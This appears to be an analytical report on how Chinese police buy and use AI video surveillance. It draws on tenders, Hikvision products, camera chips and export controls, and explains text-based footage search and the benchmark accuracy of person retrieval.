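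With a watch list of about ten million faces, the system may miss at most 0.1 percent of the people on the list and wrongly flag at most 0.01 percent of those who are not. At Shanghai's volume, that still allows thousands of false alarms a day. An alert must arrive within a tenth of a second. For people wearing masks, the police accept up to 0.5 percent misses and 0.1 percent false alarms, even though the list is only about one million faces.

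City Eye's planned functions include tracing people and vehicles, mapping relationships and detecting unusual movements, but not searching by typed descriptions of a scene. Shanghai's two documents thus describe an older system for matching faces and a newer one for interpreting scenes. Pudong's police are adding the newer system to the older one without replacing it.

### The missing new cameras

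None of the later documents mentions a large model or a chip speed much higher than in 2022. A specification would probably include at least one of these if police were buying cameras with large models inside.

| Police document | New cameras | Stated computing power | Free-text functions | Huawei equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changzhou, tendered December 2022 | 565 | 0.7 to 4 TOPS per camera | None in the camera specifications | A display screen |
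| Pudong, April 2026 | None | At least 140 TOPS per server card | Finding a camera by text or voice | None named |
| Xuchang, August 2026 | None | Server cards with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, no TOPS figure | Footage search and alerts | An existing camera platform |
| Beihai, service for 2026–2028 | At least 10 | Server cards equivalent to the T4, no TOPS figure | None | More than 3,600 existing cameras, plus storage |
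| Shanghai City Eye, undated | None | At least 40 TOPS per card in the face-search servers | None | None named |

The five documents show that police can acquire the most distinctive new functions without buying new cameras, and that a force that budgets for "AI" may be spending the money on a server room. They are far too few to establish what police across China are not buying, and they do not refute Olcott, who describes orders for AI cameras in Yaodu and Datong.

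The purchase documents also supply some of the evidence about Huawei that Olcott's article lacks. Beihai's equipment lists include 3,683 cameras from Huawei's M2141 series. Of these, 2,600 capture faces in 1,300 residential compounds, 946 are part of a school security project and 137 are along one road. They are existing models, which the Beihai Public Security Bureau is paying to maintain for another two or three years. Huawei also made the storage equipment for the school project, while Hikvision supplied most of the city's traffic cameras and the emergency call boxes in its schools. Xuchang's document confirms that Huawei's platform is in use there but doesn't show any new purchase from the company.

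### Keeping the camera and replacing the server

Where authorities replace only the local server, they install what the *Financial Times* calls an "AI PC". The existing cameras keep sending the same compressed video, and a faster chip in the new machine runs the new software. One machine can serve cameras from several manufacturers if it can read their video.

None of the five police forces orders an AI PC, but Pudong and Xuchang apply the same idea further up the network, using servers in their own computer rooms. Every stream under analysis has to reach those servers, so Xuchang's police ask for equipment that can receive at least 1,024 megabits a second, enough for about 250 high-definition streams.

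Using servers is not necessarily cheaper than buying better cameras. Xuchang's whole budget divided by its 200 live streams comes to about 13,100 yuan per stream, more than three times the average price of a camera in Changzhou. This overstates the cost of the servers, because the budget also covers the portable device, 15 workstations, 30 monitors and a video wall of about 12 square metres. Even so, a force that wanted to watch the same 200 places permanently might do as well to buy 200 better cameras.

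Sharing computing capacity among cameras saves money because a chip inside a camera can analyze only what that camera sees, and it does little when the street is empty. Police in Xuchang can draw an area on a map and analyze footage from the cameras inside it, or upload recordings from any camera after a crime. Replacing all the cameras in a city with 10,000 of them would cost about 96 million yuan at 9,600 yuan each, but most investigations involve a few dozen cameras and a few hours of footage.

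Alerts are harder to share in this way. Nobody knows in advance which camera will film a fight, so a system that analyses 200 streams will miss a fight filmed by any other camera. Servers are well suited to searching footage after the event, but continuous alerts across a whole network require either a lot of central computing or chips in the cameras. This may be the best practical argument for the new cameras. It would also explain why the insiders in Olcott's article say the first ones are for areas around government and military sites, where police want constant monitoring.

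An old camera also limits what even the best server can do. Xuchang's police want the software to detect a person only 15 pixels wide and 25 high. At that size, the software may make out a dark coat, but the face covers just a few pixels, and no model can recover details the camera did not record.

### Who writes the specifications

Payment terms give some idea of how far a tender is from a working system. Pudong's police will pay 30 percent on signing, 50 percent on delivery and the last 20 percent after a successful trial. Xuchang's contractor receives nothing until the police accept the finished project. In Beihai each payment also depends on the money arriving from the government's budget, so a supplier that finishes on time may still have to wait to be paid. Even Changzhou's contract does not show how well the cameras worked.

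The police may not have chosen these specifications entirely themselves. Pudong's tender requires each card to have a memory bandwidth of at least 204.8 gigabytes a second. Police have no obvious reason to need 204.8 rather than 200, and the figure looks copied from a particular product's data sheet. This does not prove that the tender was rigged, because Pudong's police say bidders may offer alternatives to the technical parameters.

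The Shanghai Public Security Bureau's City Eye requirements give two speeds for the same face-matching machine. The speed is 500 comparisons a second in a general description, but at least 1,000 in a mandatory requirement a few lines later. Eight machines at the lower speed would exactly meet the expected peak of 4,000 records a second. Perhaps a supplier provided the description and an official later raised the target. The numbers in a specification may not come from a study of what officers need.

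Higher police authorities also influence what cities buy. Beihai's police say they need their expansion partly to pass assessments by the regional police department. Each month, the ministry automatically samples face cameras from every province to check the quality of their pictures and whether they arrive on time. A city may therefore buy capacity because higher authorities monitor its uploads, whether or not its detectives have asked for more.

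Published documents probably leave out the most sensitive purchases. Pudong's contractor must accept that any text with a grey background is unsuitable for publication, and may not demonstrate the project to others without permission. Shanghai's police disguised some words in the City Eye document, writing *RL* for *renlian*, "face", and *ZDRY* for *zhongdian renyuan*, "key persons". They seem to have used an automatic search and replace, because the letters *WA* replace the end of one word and the beginning of the next in the Chinese for "cross-network security boundary". A researcher who counts notices containing the ordinary word for "face", as ChinaFile did for earlier years, could easily miss such a document.

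The selection is also skewed toward wealthy areas. Two of the five documents come from Shanghai, a rich city that publishes long, detailed tenders, and Pudong's police can pay for experiments that a poor county could not afford. A third comes from Changzhou, in the prosperous Yangtze delta. The documents from Beihai and Xuchang add some variety, but none of the five comes from a rural county or from Xinjiang.

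## Chips and models inside the new cameras

Hikvision makes cameras with large models inside, though none of the five police documents includes an order for one. It calls the models Guanlan, or "watching the waves". According to the summary of its annual report for 2025, Hikvision first released them in 2023 (Hikvision, 2026). It launched them internationally in April 2025.

### Hikvision's Guanlan models

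Guanlan is a family of models. At the international launch, Hikvision (2025) described three layers. Foundation models learn general skills from very large datasets, industry models adapt those skills to a field such as traffic, and task models each do one job. Some foundation models work with images, some with language and some with both.

Hikvision's product page *Guanlan large-scale AI models* mentions billions of parameters, the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns, but does not give the size of the model in any particular camera. A camera may well run a much smaller version of a model trained in a data centre.

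The cameras with Guanlan are called DeepinViewX and use its vision models. In July 2025, Hikvision released a group of tube-shaped "bullet" cameras in this line (Hikvision, 2025). The company says the algorithm runs on the camera, which sends alarms without relying on the network or a central server. One camera has three lenses and can detect people and vehicles 120 metres away at night.

Hikvision's sales brochure *DeepinViewX Cameras with Guanlan* lists the cameras' functions. Most of the fixed models guard perimeters, mainly by distinguishing people and vehicles from animals, headlights and swaying leaves. Others detect hard hats, forklifts, smoking or blocked fire exits, or label a vehicle's colour, type and make. Two motorised models with a 42-times zoom also recognise faces and number plates. The brochure does not list typed search as a function of any of the cameras.

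Much of this resembles what Hikvision sold in 2020, when its cameras could already switch between face recognition, hard hat detection, perimeter protection and queue management, according to Biometric Update's *Hikvision upgrades biometric surveillance camera line with new deep learning algorithms*. The main selling point of the new cameras is accuracy. Hikvision advertises 90 percent fewer false alarms than conventional AI cameras in laboratory tests, half as many repeated alarms and twice the detection range. At the April 2025 launch, it had promised more than 99 percent fewer false alarms than "conventional cameras" in project tests.

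These are sales claims. Hikvision does not disclose the test scenes, the older cameras' false alarm rate, or the share of intruders each camera missed. The last figure matters because a camera can reduce false alarms by raising fewer alarms overall.

The brochure gives no chip name, TOPS figure or memory size, so it is unclear whether the new chips are faster than the 4 TOPS of Changzhou's best cameras from 2022. DeepinViewX is also the name Hikvision uses abroad, and Chinese police may buy different models.

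### Cameras, recorders and servers

At the end of July 2025, Hikvision (2025) released traffic cameras that check whether drivers are wearing seat belts or using phones, and others that detect fallen objects, pedestrians and stopped vehicles. They use a Transformer, a type of neural network that weighs each part of an image against all the others. If a driver wears a black belt over a black coat, the network can combine the driver's posture with the few visible pieces of the belt to tell whether it is fastened. Hikvision claims 60 to 75 percent fewer false alarms, depending on the function. It also sells servers that add the same traffic-incident detection to existing cameras.

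Text search is built into recorders and software platforms rather than the cameras. Hikvision (2025) introduced it in June 2025 in AcuSeek, a recorder that stores video from a group of cameras and finds footage from phrases such as "white van". In September 2025 Hikvision added AcuSeek to two of its software platforms. HIKO, a newer assistant that Hikvision (2026) announced in September 2026, is also part of a software platform and a phone app. It lets users change settings, request alerts and look for people in ordinary language.

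Some products divide one task between camera and server. Hikvision's "owl camera", which watches for dangerous practices at work sites, has a wide lens that finds a person and a motorised lens that zooms in and follows them. The camera takes pictures of suspected violations, and a back-end system rechecks them to remove false alarms. Hikvision claims 95 percent accuracy for this combination. Because the server examines only a few pictures, it can use a bigger model than would be practical for continuous video.

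| Hikvision product | Announced | Where the analysis or search takes place | Main functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepinViewX cameras | April 2025, with further models in July | Camera | Detecting people, vehicles and a fixed list of objects and events, with face and plate recognition in some models |
| AcuSeek recorder | June 2025 | Recorder | Text search |
| Traffic cameras | July 2025 | Camera | Detecting missing seat belts, phone use and road incidents |
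| Traffic servers | July 2025 | Server | Detecting road incidents on video from existing cameras |
| Owl camera | In the report for 2025 | Camera, then back-end system | Detecting violations at work sites |
| HIKO assistant | September 2026 | Software platform and app | Settings, alerts and searches in ordinary language |

The products that respond to typed language are thus recorders and software platforms, while the cameras work with fixed categories. Consistent with this, Hikvision's managers described four steps to investors in July 2026: turning the physical world into signals, extracting meaning from the signals, combining that meaning with existing knowledge, and deciding what to do. They said that sensing devices such as cameras handle the first two steps, and that language and multimodal models are first used in the third.

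The boundary may be moving. An investor on the same call said that Hikvision's newly released Guanlan white paper placed AI agents on devices.

The managers also gave the best available sales figure, saying Hikvision had sold more than 100,000 text-search units since March 2025. If each served 16 cameras, they would bring the function to 1.6 million cameras without any work on the cameras themselves. But the total covers all customers, and the managers did not say what share went to the police. Hikvision's revenue from public bodies in China grew by 4.7 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 13.6 percent from small and medium businesses.

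### From the sensor to a message

The processor in a smart camera combines several specialised circuits on one chip. The American company Texas Instruments has published the layout of a typical example, the AM62A, which has four general-purpose cores, an image signal processor, a video encoder, a 2 TOPS accelerator for neural networks and a connection to memory. There is no sign that Chinese police cameras use this chip, but their processors need the same parts.

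If the woman at the bus station is in view of such a camera for ten seconds, the sensor captures her 250 times at 25 frames a second. For each frame, the sensor sends the chip a grid of brightness values measured through red, green and blue filters. The image signal processor fills in each pixel's missing colours, reduces noise, corrects lens distortion and balances bright and dark areas.

Many new chips also use a neural network at this stage to improve pictures taken at night. AIoT 星图研究院, a Chinese research firm that surveyed home-camera chips in 2026, warns that this method still causes delays and leaves trails behind moving objects.

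The encoder then compresses a full-size copy of the finished image into ordinary video. A smaller copy goes to the accelerator, where a detection network draws boxes around people, faces and vehicles and gives each box a score. Tracking software predicts where each box should appear in the next frame. If it finds a new box near that spot, it assigns the same track number, so the 250 images of the woman become one track.

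While the track lasts, the chip rates each picture of her for size, sharpness, angle and light, and keeps the best one. Only this picture has to go through the slower networks, which produce a feature vector and attributes such as a hat or backpack. A simple behaviour alert, such as one for crossing a line, may need neither, because the software only has to check whether her track crosses the line.

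The camera then sends a message upstream with the time, its ID number, the attributes, the vector and usually the cropped picture. For an alert, it may add a short clip.

Choosing one frame saves a great deal of computing because the slower networks run once per person instead of 250 times. It works less well in a crowd, where people block the camera's view of one another, tracks break, and the woman may end up as three separate records. If the chip picks a frame in which she is looking away, a better recognition model in the data centre can do little to identify her unless someone has kept the video.

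Heat makes it hard to solve such problems with a much bigger chip. The AM62A uses less than 2 watts at room temperature, but its limit rises to 5 watts at 125°C, and a sealed camera housing in the summer sun can't easily shed heat. AIoT 星图研究院 found that most chips for home cameras offer 1 to 2 TOPS. More computing power would sharply increase heat and cost.

### Making a large model small

Hikvision says its engineers halved the memory its large models need by improving the models' structure and compressing them. The company does not explain how they did this, but two techniques are standard in the industry.

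With distillation, engineers train a small model to copy a large one. They might show both models a picture of someone pushing a bicycle at dusk. A human label would simply be "pedestrian". The large model may answer 70 percent pedestrian, 28 percent cyclist and 2 percent something else, which also teaches the small model what the picture resembles. A common measure of the gap between their answers is

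$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where *p* is the large model's probability for each category and *q* is the small model's. If the small model answers 90, 8 and 2 percent, the gap is about 0.17. Training adjusts its parameters to bring the gap closer to zero, over millions of pictures. For face or body recognition, the small model learns to produce feature vectors close to those of the large one.

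Distillation needs no human labels, so a manufacturer can train the small model on any footage it holds. But the small model also learns the large model's mistakes, and because it has fewer parameters, it tends to do worse on rare cases.

Quantisation keeps the same parameters but stores each one in fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 values, while four allow only 16. If the parameters in part of a network lie between −0.8 and 0.8, the 8-bit values are about 0.006 apart, and a parameter of 0.31 becomes 0.309. With 4 bits, the values are 0.114 apart and the same parameter becomes 0.343, an error about 25 times as large. Many of these errors cancel out across a network. Models usually lose little accuracy at 8 bits, but 4 bits can noticeably reduce it, especially in small models.

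Hikvision's reported 50 percent cut in memory use is plausible, since going from 16 to 8 bits would alone halve it. The company does not report how much the cut reduced accuracy.

### Can a language model fit in a camera?

Olcott attributes text search to the integration of large language models "into devices" and describes specialised chips in the new products that power multimodal models. This could mean that each new camera contains something like a chatbot. A simple test is to compare the memory of camera chips with the memory such a model needs. In bytes, that is the model's number of parameters multiplied by the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

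AIoT 星图研究院 published specifications for dozens of home-camera chips. Police cameras may have better chips, but the table gives an idea of what the main suppliers sell. HiSilicon is Huawei's chip subsidiary, and SigmaStar and Rockchip are Chinese competitors.

| Chip | Released | TOPS | Memory | Largest model, according to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSilicon Hi3516CV610 | April 2024 | 1 | Probably 128 MB | 200 million parameters |
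| HiSilicon Hi3516CV608 | June 2025 | 0.2 | 64 MB | No figure |
| Fullhan MC632X | 2024 | 0.5 | 64 or 128 MB | No figure |
| Fullhan FH885XV500 | 2024 | 1 | 128 or 256 MB | No figure |
| Fullhan MC635X | 2024 | Up to 1.5 | 64 to 256 MB | No figure |
| SigmaStar SSC388G | December 2024 | 3.2 | Separate memory chip | 200 million parameters |
| Rockchip RV1126B | April 2025 | 3 | Up to 4 GB in separate chips | Between 1 and 2 billion parameters |

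The survey lists the Hi3516CV610's memory as "1GB". This almost certainly means one gigabit, or 128 megabytes, because the survey lists memory for smaller chips of the same kind in megabits.

An image model with 100 million parameters takes up 100 MB of memory if each parameter is stored at 8 bits. On a chip with 128 MB, that leaves 28 MB for the operating system, the video encoder and the images themselves. One uncompressed 4K frame takes about 12 MB, so two frames would nearly fill the remaining space. The model fits comfortably in 256 MB, or in 128 MB if engineers store it at 4 bits.

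Speed is a limit too. A Transformer of this size might divide an image into 200 patches and use each parameter for about one multiplication and one addition per patch, or 40 billion operations per image. A 1 TOPS chip could process 25 images a second in theory and considerably fewer in practice, with no capacity left for other work. It could still run the model on selected pictures, which is another reason to track people and choose the best frame.

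A language model with 7 billion parameters is far too large for most of these chips. Even at 4 bits it needs 3.5 GB, about 14 times the memory of the largest Fullhan chip in the table. It could just fit in the 4 GB that Rockchip's chip can address, but it would run very slowly. According to the survey, that chip generates a little over ten tokens (words or parts of words) a second with models of up to 1 or 2 billion parameters. The chip has to read nearly the whole model from memory to generate each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model might produce one or two a second. A 40-token description would take around half a minute, and the person being described would have left the camera's view by then.

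In a survey of models for phones and similar devices, Chen and Shu (2026) list several smaller models that handle both images and text, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, these need roughly 0.9 to 1.5 GB of memory. An expensive camera with a few gigabytes of memory could use one to describe an occasional picture.

A camera can run a language model only if the model is small and the camera has an unusually large memory, and Hikvision has not shown that its cameras do this. AIoT 星图研究院 expects large models on home cameras to handle simple tasks on single frames, such as recognising a human figure, while complex scenes still go to the cloud. The 7-billion-parameter models that camera companies already sell as a service abroad also run in the cloud.

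In Olcott's sentence, "devices" probably includes recorders. A recorder has mains power, a fan and room for memory, and one copy of the language model can serve all its cameras. Text search doesn't need a language model in the camera, since software can compare a typed phrase with feature vectors in the recorder.

### What the camera no longer has to send

Reducing network traffic is a stronger reason to analyze video on the camera. A video stream of 4 megabits a second produces about 43 GB a day. If the camera detects 10,000 people in that time and sends a one-kilobyte feature vector for each, it sends 10 MB, less than a four-thousandth as much. In a city with 10,000 such cameras, sending all the video for central analysis would require 40 gigabits a second around the clock, while sending only the vectors would average about 9 megabits a second.

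Police want pictures and video as well as vectors. Sending a 100-kilobyte picture with each detection raises the daily total per camera to about 1 GB. An officer who receives an alert will want to see live video, and an investigator may need the recording weeks later. Thirty days of video takes up 1.3 terabytes per camera. The recording can stay on a local server until somebody requests it, which reduces network traffic but not the cost of storage.

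In May 2026 Hikvision launched a separate product for storage, Guanlan Encoding, which uses a vision model to find people and vehicles, preserves their detail and compresses the background heavily (Hikvision, 2026). The company claims average savings of 30 to 50 percent, which would cut the 43 GB a day to between 22 and 30 GB. Roughly 70 percent of security footage is static or otherwise of little value, according to PR Newswire's *How large-scale AI drives the evolution of video encoding to intelligent understanding* (2026), a release promoting the technology. But a parked car in the background may matter months later, and heavy compression could have made its number plate illegible.

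On-device analysis also reduces delay. For central analysis, the camera must compress the video, the network must carry it, and a server must decode it and have free capacity to process it. A camera that does its own analysis can skip these steps and work on the original image, before compression blurs small details. Experts told Olcott that the newer systems alert the authorities faster. This probably saves seconds at most, while officers may need several minutes to arrive. The camera can keep analyzing video when its connection fails, but it still needs a connection to send an alert.

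The effect on cost is less clear. Olcott reports that customers can cut their cloud computing bills by doing more of the processing in cameras and local servers. Police forces such as Pudong's and Xuchang's buy their own servers, so they would save money by needing fewer machines. But Hikvision, on its product page, recommends analysis near the camera to reduce delay and central analysis to reduce computing costs.

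Police must also send the camera new software and, if it checks faces itself, an up-to-date watch list. Updating the recognition model, like changing suppliers, can make new vectors incompatible with old ones. When that happens, a force can search its older records with the new model only if it kept the pictures and has servers to compute new vectors from them.

### Huawei's cameras and chips

Huawei sells video equipment under the name HoloSens. The only Huawei cameras in the police documents are the older M2141s in Beihai. It remains unclear which of the company's current cameras run a large model, and on what chip.

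Huawei has a counterpart to the "AI PC", the HoloSens IVS1800. En's undated fan-site article, *Huawei HoloSens IVS1800 officially launched*, describes it as a compact machine that stores, analyses and searches video for places such as bank branches, supermarkets and residential communities. It runs on the Ascend 310, one of Huawei's own AI processors. Because the machine analyses the video, the cameras connected to it can be simple.

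Huawei's role in other companies' cameras is easier to document. AIoT 星图研究院 estimates that HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, shipped about 50 million camera chips in 2025, about 35 million of them for consumer cameras. Its customers include Dahua, Hikvision's main rival. A camera sold under another brand may therefore contain a Huawei chip, so a count of Huawei cameras in police tenders would understate the company's role.

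HiSilicon's main products for this market were the two chips in the table, with a faster successor planned for 2026. Its Hi3516CV610 has 1 TOPS, a quarter of the speed of the best cameras that Changzhou's police bought in 2022. Newer chips are not necessarily more powerful, since much of the demand is for cheap chips that use little power.

### Fullhan and the export controls

The survey also supports what Olcott's unnamed source said about Fullhan. AIoT 星图研究院 independently describes the company as a leading chip supplier that depends so heavily on Hikvision that smaller customers cannot be sure of getting chips. The survey does not identify which chips go into police cameras.

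American export controls hit HiSilicon first. The US government restricted sales of American technology to Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 it extended the rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American equipment. HiSilicon relies on other companies to manufacture its chips. By 2021 it could no longer supply its camera customers properly, and more than 20 new Chinese companies entered the market to replace it. AIoT 星图研究院 reports that nearly all of them have since left.

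HiSilicon had returned to the market with the Hi3516CV610 by April 2024 despite the controls, and China's camera makers now have several domestic chip suppliers. Foreign customers remain wary, and the research firm attributes HiSilicon's small share of overseas sales to compliance problems.

Camera chips are hard to restrict with such controls because they don't need the most advanced factories. Engineers classify manufacturing processes by a nominal size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. More than 80 percent of home camera chips use a 22-nanometre process, and HiSilicon's two use a 28-nanometre one. Fullhan's MC635X uses a 12-nanometre process, which is rare because preparing a chip for production at 14 nanometres costs three to four times as much as at 22. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, the controls deny Huawei Nvidia's best processors and the Dutch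 company ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Making a 28-nanometre camera chip doesn't require either of them.

Servers are more exposed, because large models run best on the kind of processor that the controls restrict. Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, said in 2025 that the restrictions had forced the company to build its own supply chain at home. *China's security state sells an AI dream* reports that several speakers at a police technology conference in Beijing acknowledged the difficulties American restrictions had caused and promised to overcome them with Chinese alternatives. Scarce server chips may give police another reason to do some of the analysis in cameras, though none of the purchase documents mentions this.

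By 2026 the more immediate problem was a memory shortage. Chip factories had shifted production to the expensive memory that AI data centres use, and prices for the older types used in cameras had doubled. AIoT 星图研究院 found that this raised the price of camera chips by 20 to 40 percent. Hikvision increased its inventory from 20.5 billion to 29.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 to cope with shortages and rising prices. A camera that runs a language model would need several gigabytes of memory, while an ordinary one needs 128 or 256 megabytes, so at these prices it is cheaper to run the model on a recorder that many cameras share.

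## Searching footage with a written description

Text search is the main reason to put a multimodal model in a recorder. It is also the clearest gain in the *Financial Times* article, which gives the example of an operator who types "a woman wearing a red hat" and gets the matching video. Police could already search by attribute or picture, so the size of the gain depends on what written descriptions add to those two methods.

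### Pictures, menus and sentences

Picture search compares the feature vector of a supplied image with stored ones, so it requires a picture, which witnesses rarely have. It works on a very large scale. The Shanghai Public Security Bureau wants each of its search machines to hold a billion face vectors and return results within seconds.

In attribute search, software fills in a kind of form each time it detects a person, and officers later filter the forms. Shaanxi Administration for Market Regulation's *公共安全视频解析对象属性描述规范* (2024), a standard that the provincial police proposed, sets out the fields. The software must record a person's sex, hairstyle, and the style and colour of their coat and trousers, as well as whether they have an umbrella, mask, hat, glasses or bag. The style and colour of the hat are optional. An officer could therefore pick "woman" and "hat" from menus, and also "red"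 if the supplier's software had recorded the hat's colour.

Shaanxi's standard is recent, but it extends a police database standard from 2017. Another police standard from 2019, *GA/T 2000.266-2019*, contains only codes for the characteristics of caps. Changzhou's 2022 contract lists face attributes for its cameras, but hats are not among them, and it has no list of body attributes.

Police could type some searches before multimodal models arrived. Shanghai's requirements, for example, include finding a person's file by name, identity number or home address. But police could not search by describing a scene in their own words. Many cameras from the mid-2010s also recorded only video, so their footage had no attributes to filter by.

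Searching with a written description helps most when police are looking for details that nobody listed in advance. The Shaanxi standard has a required field for whether a scooter has a quilt fitted against the wind. It also has fields for a bicycle's type and colour, but none for a man pushing the bicycle instead of riding it, or for a bent wheel.

Text search also helps with old recordings. If police add a new attribute today, last month's forms lack it, and software has to reprocess the video. A vector from a multimodal model isn't tied to a particular question, so an officer can search last month's vectors for something nobody thought of at the time. For footage from before the upgrade, police first have to compute new vectors from saved pictures or video.

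| Method | What the officer supplies | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture search | An image of the person or vehicle | Can lead to an identity | Useless without an image |
| Attribute search | Choices from a fixed list | Exact conditions, including "no hat" | Covers only what the list contains |
| Text search | A description in ordinary words | Covers unforeseen details | Returns resemblances, in order, whether or not any of them is right |

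### How a sentence can match a picture

To search footage with a written description, software compares a vector for the text with vectors for the images. Engineers make these vectors comparable by training two neural networks together, an image encoder and a text encoder. A diagram on Hikvision's *Network Video Recorders* product page shows both encoders, with the caption "Dog in the snow" as an example of the training material.

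Hikvision does not publish its exact method. The usual one comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. The training software takes a batch of *N* captioned pictures and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every picture *i* and every caption *j*. A batch of 1,000 gives a million similarities, of which only 1,000 belong to true pairs. The software then adjusts both encoders to reduce

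$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for picture *i*, and τ controls how strongly the highest similarities dominate. A picture whose own caption has a probability of 80 percent adds 0.22 to the sum, while one whose caption has a probability of 10 percent adds 2.30. A second term usually does the same for matching captions to pictures. After the model trains on many millions of pairs, the vector for "a red hat" points in much the same direction as the vectors for pictures of red hats.

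To run a search, the text encoder turns the query into a vector *q*. Software compares it with each stored picture vector *v* by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,v)=\frac{\sum_k q_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k q_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Suppose each vector had only three numbers and the query "a woman wearing a red hat" became (2, 2, 1), which has a length of 3.

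| Stored picture | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a red hat | (6, 3, 2) | 20 ÷ (3 × 7) | 0.95 |
| Bareheaded woman in a red scarf | (2, 1, 2) | 8 ÷ (3 × 3) | 0.89 |
| Man on a bicycle | (2, −1, 2) | 4 ÷ (3 × 3) | 0.44 |

The software lists the pictures in this order. If the woman in the hat had never passed a camera, the woman in the scarf would come first, still with a score of 0.89.

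Real vectors are much longer, and their individual numbers have no simple meaning. *wemm-video-search*, a small program built on a model from the Chinese company Tencent, cuts a video into short windows, computes 2,048 numbers for each and ranks the windows by cosine similarity. MathWorks' programming example *Automatically Search and Label Video Frames Using VLMs* uses CLIP to search aerial footage in a similar way, without extra training on that footage.

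The same stored vectors can also be searched with a picture instead of a sentence. Hikvision lists both kinds of search as uses for its model, and *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Image- and Text-Based Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes a single research model that does both.

### The index does not fit in a camera

A camera whose chip can run a small image encoder can compute a vector for each person it detects. Ranking its pictures against those from other cameras requires an index of the vectors from all the cameras, with the time and place of each, and this index has to be on a recorder or server. The text encoder may as well run there too, since it runs only once per query.

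Size is another reason to keep most of the work out of the camera. Tencent's model has 2 billion parameters, too many for ordinary camera chips. The index also grows quickly, because a vector of 2,048 four-byte numbers takes up 8 kilobytes, eight times as much as one of Shanghai's face records. A million vectors take up about 8 gigabytes. One of the server cards in Pudong's tender could read that much from memory in about 40 milliseconds, though text search in that tender finds cameras, not people. A billion vectors would take up 8 terabytes. For stores of that size, engineers usually group similar vectors and search only the groups closest to the query, which is fast but occasionally misses a match in another group.

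Incompatible vectors are a problem for text search too. If cameras from two manufacturers each computed their own vectors, a typed query would need two text encoders. A server that encodes all the video itself avoids this.

Hikvision's I/VPro recorders need Hikvision AI cameras to offer text search on every channel, and they can find only people, vehicles and objects associated with them. Its DeepinMind Pro recorders and Fusion Server Ultra servers can search for almost any object. They also work with ordinary cameras, including those of other manufacturers, so they do not require new ones.

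### How often the first result is right

Researchers have measured this kind of search since *Person Search with Natural Language Description* (2017) introduced the CUHK-PEDES dataset. The dataset contains pictures of 13,003 people from five existing collections. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote two descriptions of each picture. Two later datasets, ICFG-PEDES and RSTPReid, follow a similar plan.

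The usual score is the percentage of descriptions for which the top-ranked picture shows the right person. Any picture of that person counts, under the rule in *Improving Description-based Person Re-identification by Multi-granularity Image-text Alignments* (2019). The table combines dataset sizes from *Text-based Aerial-Ground Person Retrieval* (2025) and other papers with the scores of one recent model, *ROGLE* (2026).

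| Dataset | Pictures | People | Descriptions | Pictures searched in the test | Correct first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUHK-PEDES | 40,206 | 13,003 | Two per picture, over 23 words on average | 3,074, showing 1,000 people | 76.93% |
| ICFG-PEDES | 54,522 | 4,102 | One per picture, 37 words on average | 19,848, showing 1,000 people | 66.97% |
| RSTPReid | 20,505 | 4,101 | Two per picture | 1,000, showing 200 people | 65.20% |

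Scores on the CUHK-PEDES dataset have risen quickly. The best-known method of 2017 scored 19 percent, according to *Interactive Natural Language-based Person Search* (2020). Methods that *GEA* (2025) lists for 2021, 2022 and 2023 scored 61, 66 and 70 percent. The highest recent score is 77.88 percent, from *Harnessing Weak Pair Uncertainty for Text-based Person Search*, published in April 2026. *ROGLE*, published that June, claims to beat every existing method on this dataset, but its score is about a point lower.

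Even the best of these models puts the wrong person first in more than a fifth of searches, but the right person is among the first ten pictures 94.57 percent of the time.

Police should expect worse results, partly because of how the research queries were written. The Mechanical Turk workers were looking at the picture as they described it, and the model searches a set that includes that picture. A witness describes a stranger from memory, perhaps an hour later, and may get the coat wrong. The workers also wrote at length, whereas Hikvision limits queries to 64 characters, about a dozen English words, although a Chinese sentence of that length can hold a good deal more. Descriptions in a newer dataset are even less like police queries, averaging 80.8 words according to *LightAIR* (2026).

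*FlexiReID* (2025) reports that adding a sketch and an infrared image to the written description raised its score on CUHK-PEDES from 69.20 percent to 88.23 percent. But police who already have an infrared image of the suspect could try picture search instead.

The test pictures are also easier than street video because each is already cropped around one person. Police software first has to find the person in the full frame. Researchers have had little data for that harder task. *Person Retrieval in Surveillance Using Textual Query*, a 2021 review, discusses a team that had to write its own descriptions for a set of street scenes and did not release them.

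### Unfamiliar cameras and larger crowds

*ROGLE* scores 10 to 12 points lower on the other two datasets than on CUHK-PEDES, even though researchers normally train a separate version on each dataset's pictures. The lowest score comes from the test with the fewest people, so the number of candidates cannot fully explain the drop. RSTPReid shows each person from five viewpoints, according to *Towards Robust Text-to-Image Person Retrieval* (2026), and a bag visible from behind may be hidden from the front.

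A model usually does worse on a dataset if it wasn't trained on pictures from it. Police will normally face this problem, since nobody has written captions for footage from the cameras in Xuchang. The three standard datasets are a poor guide to the size of this drop. Two of them, ICFG-PEDES and RSTPReid, both come from one collection, MSMT17, according to *Knowing Where to Focus* (2024), so training on one and testing on the other is a weak test of how a model would perform in a new city. The dataset with the 80.8-word descriptions comes with a more suitable test, which mixes pictures from several sources and uses a language model to vary the wording of the queries.

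Scale is the bigger problem. CUHK-PEDES tests a search through 3,074 pictures, while Beihai's platform is to process 24.5 million images a day, about 8,000 times as many. As a rough estimate, if the additional people fit a description about as often as those in the test do, the number of wrong pictures ranked above the right one grows in proportion to the collection. A search that ranks the right person first 78 percent of the time among 3,000 pictures would then rank them in the top ten about 78 percent of the time among 30,000. To have the same chance with a day's images from Beihai, an officer would have to look through about 8,000 pictures.

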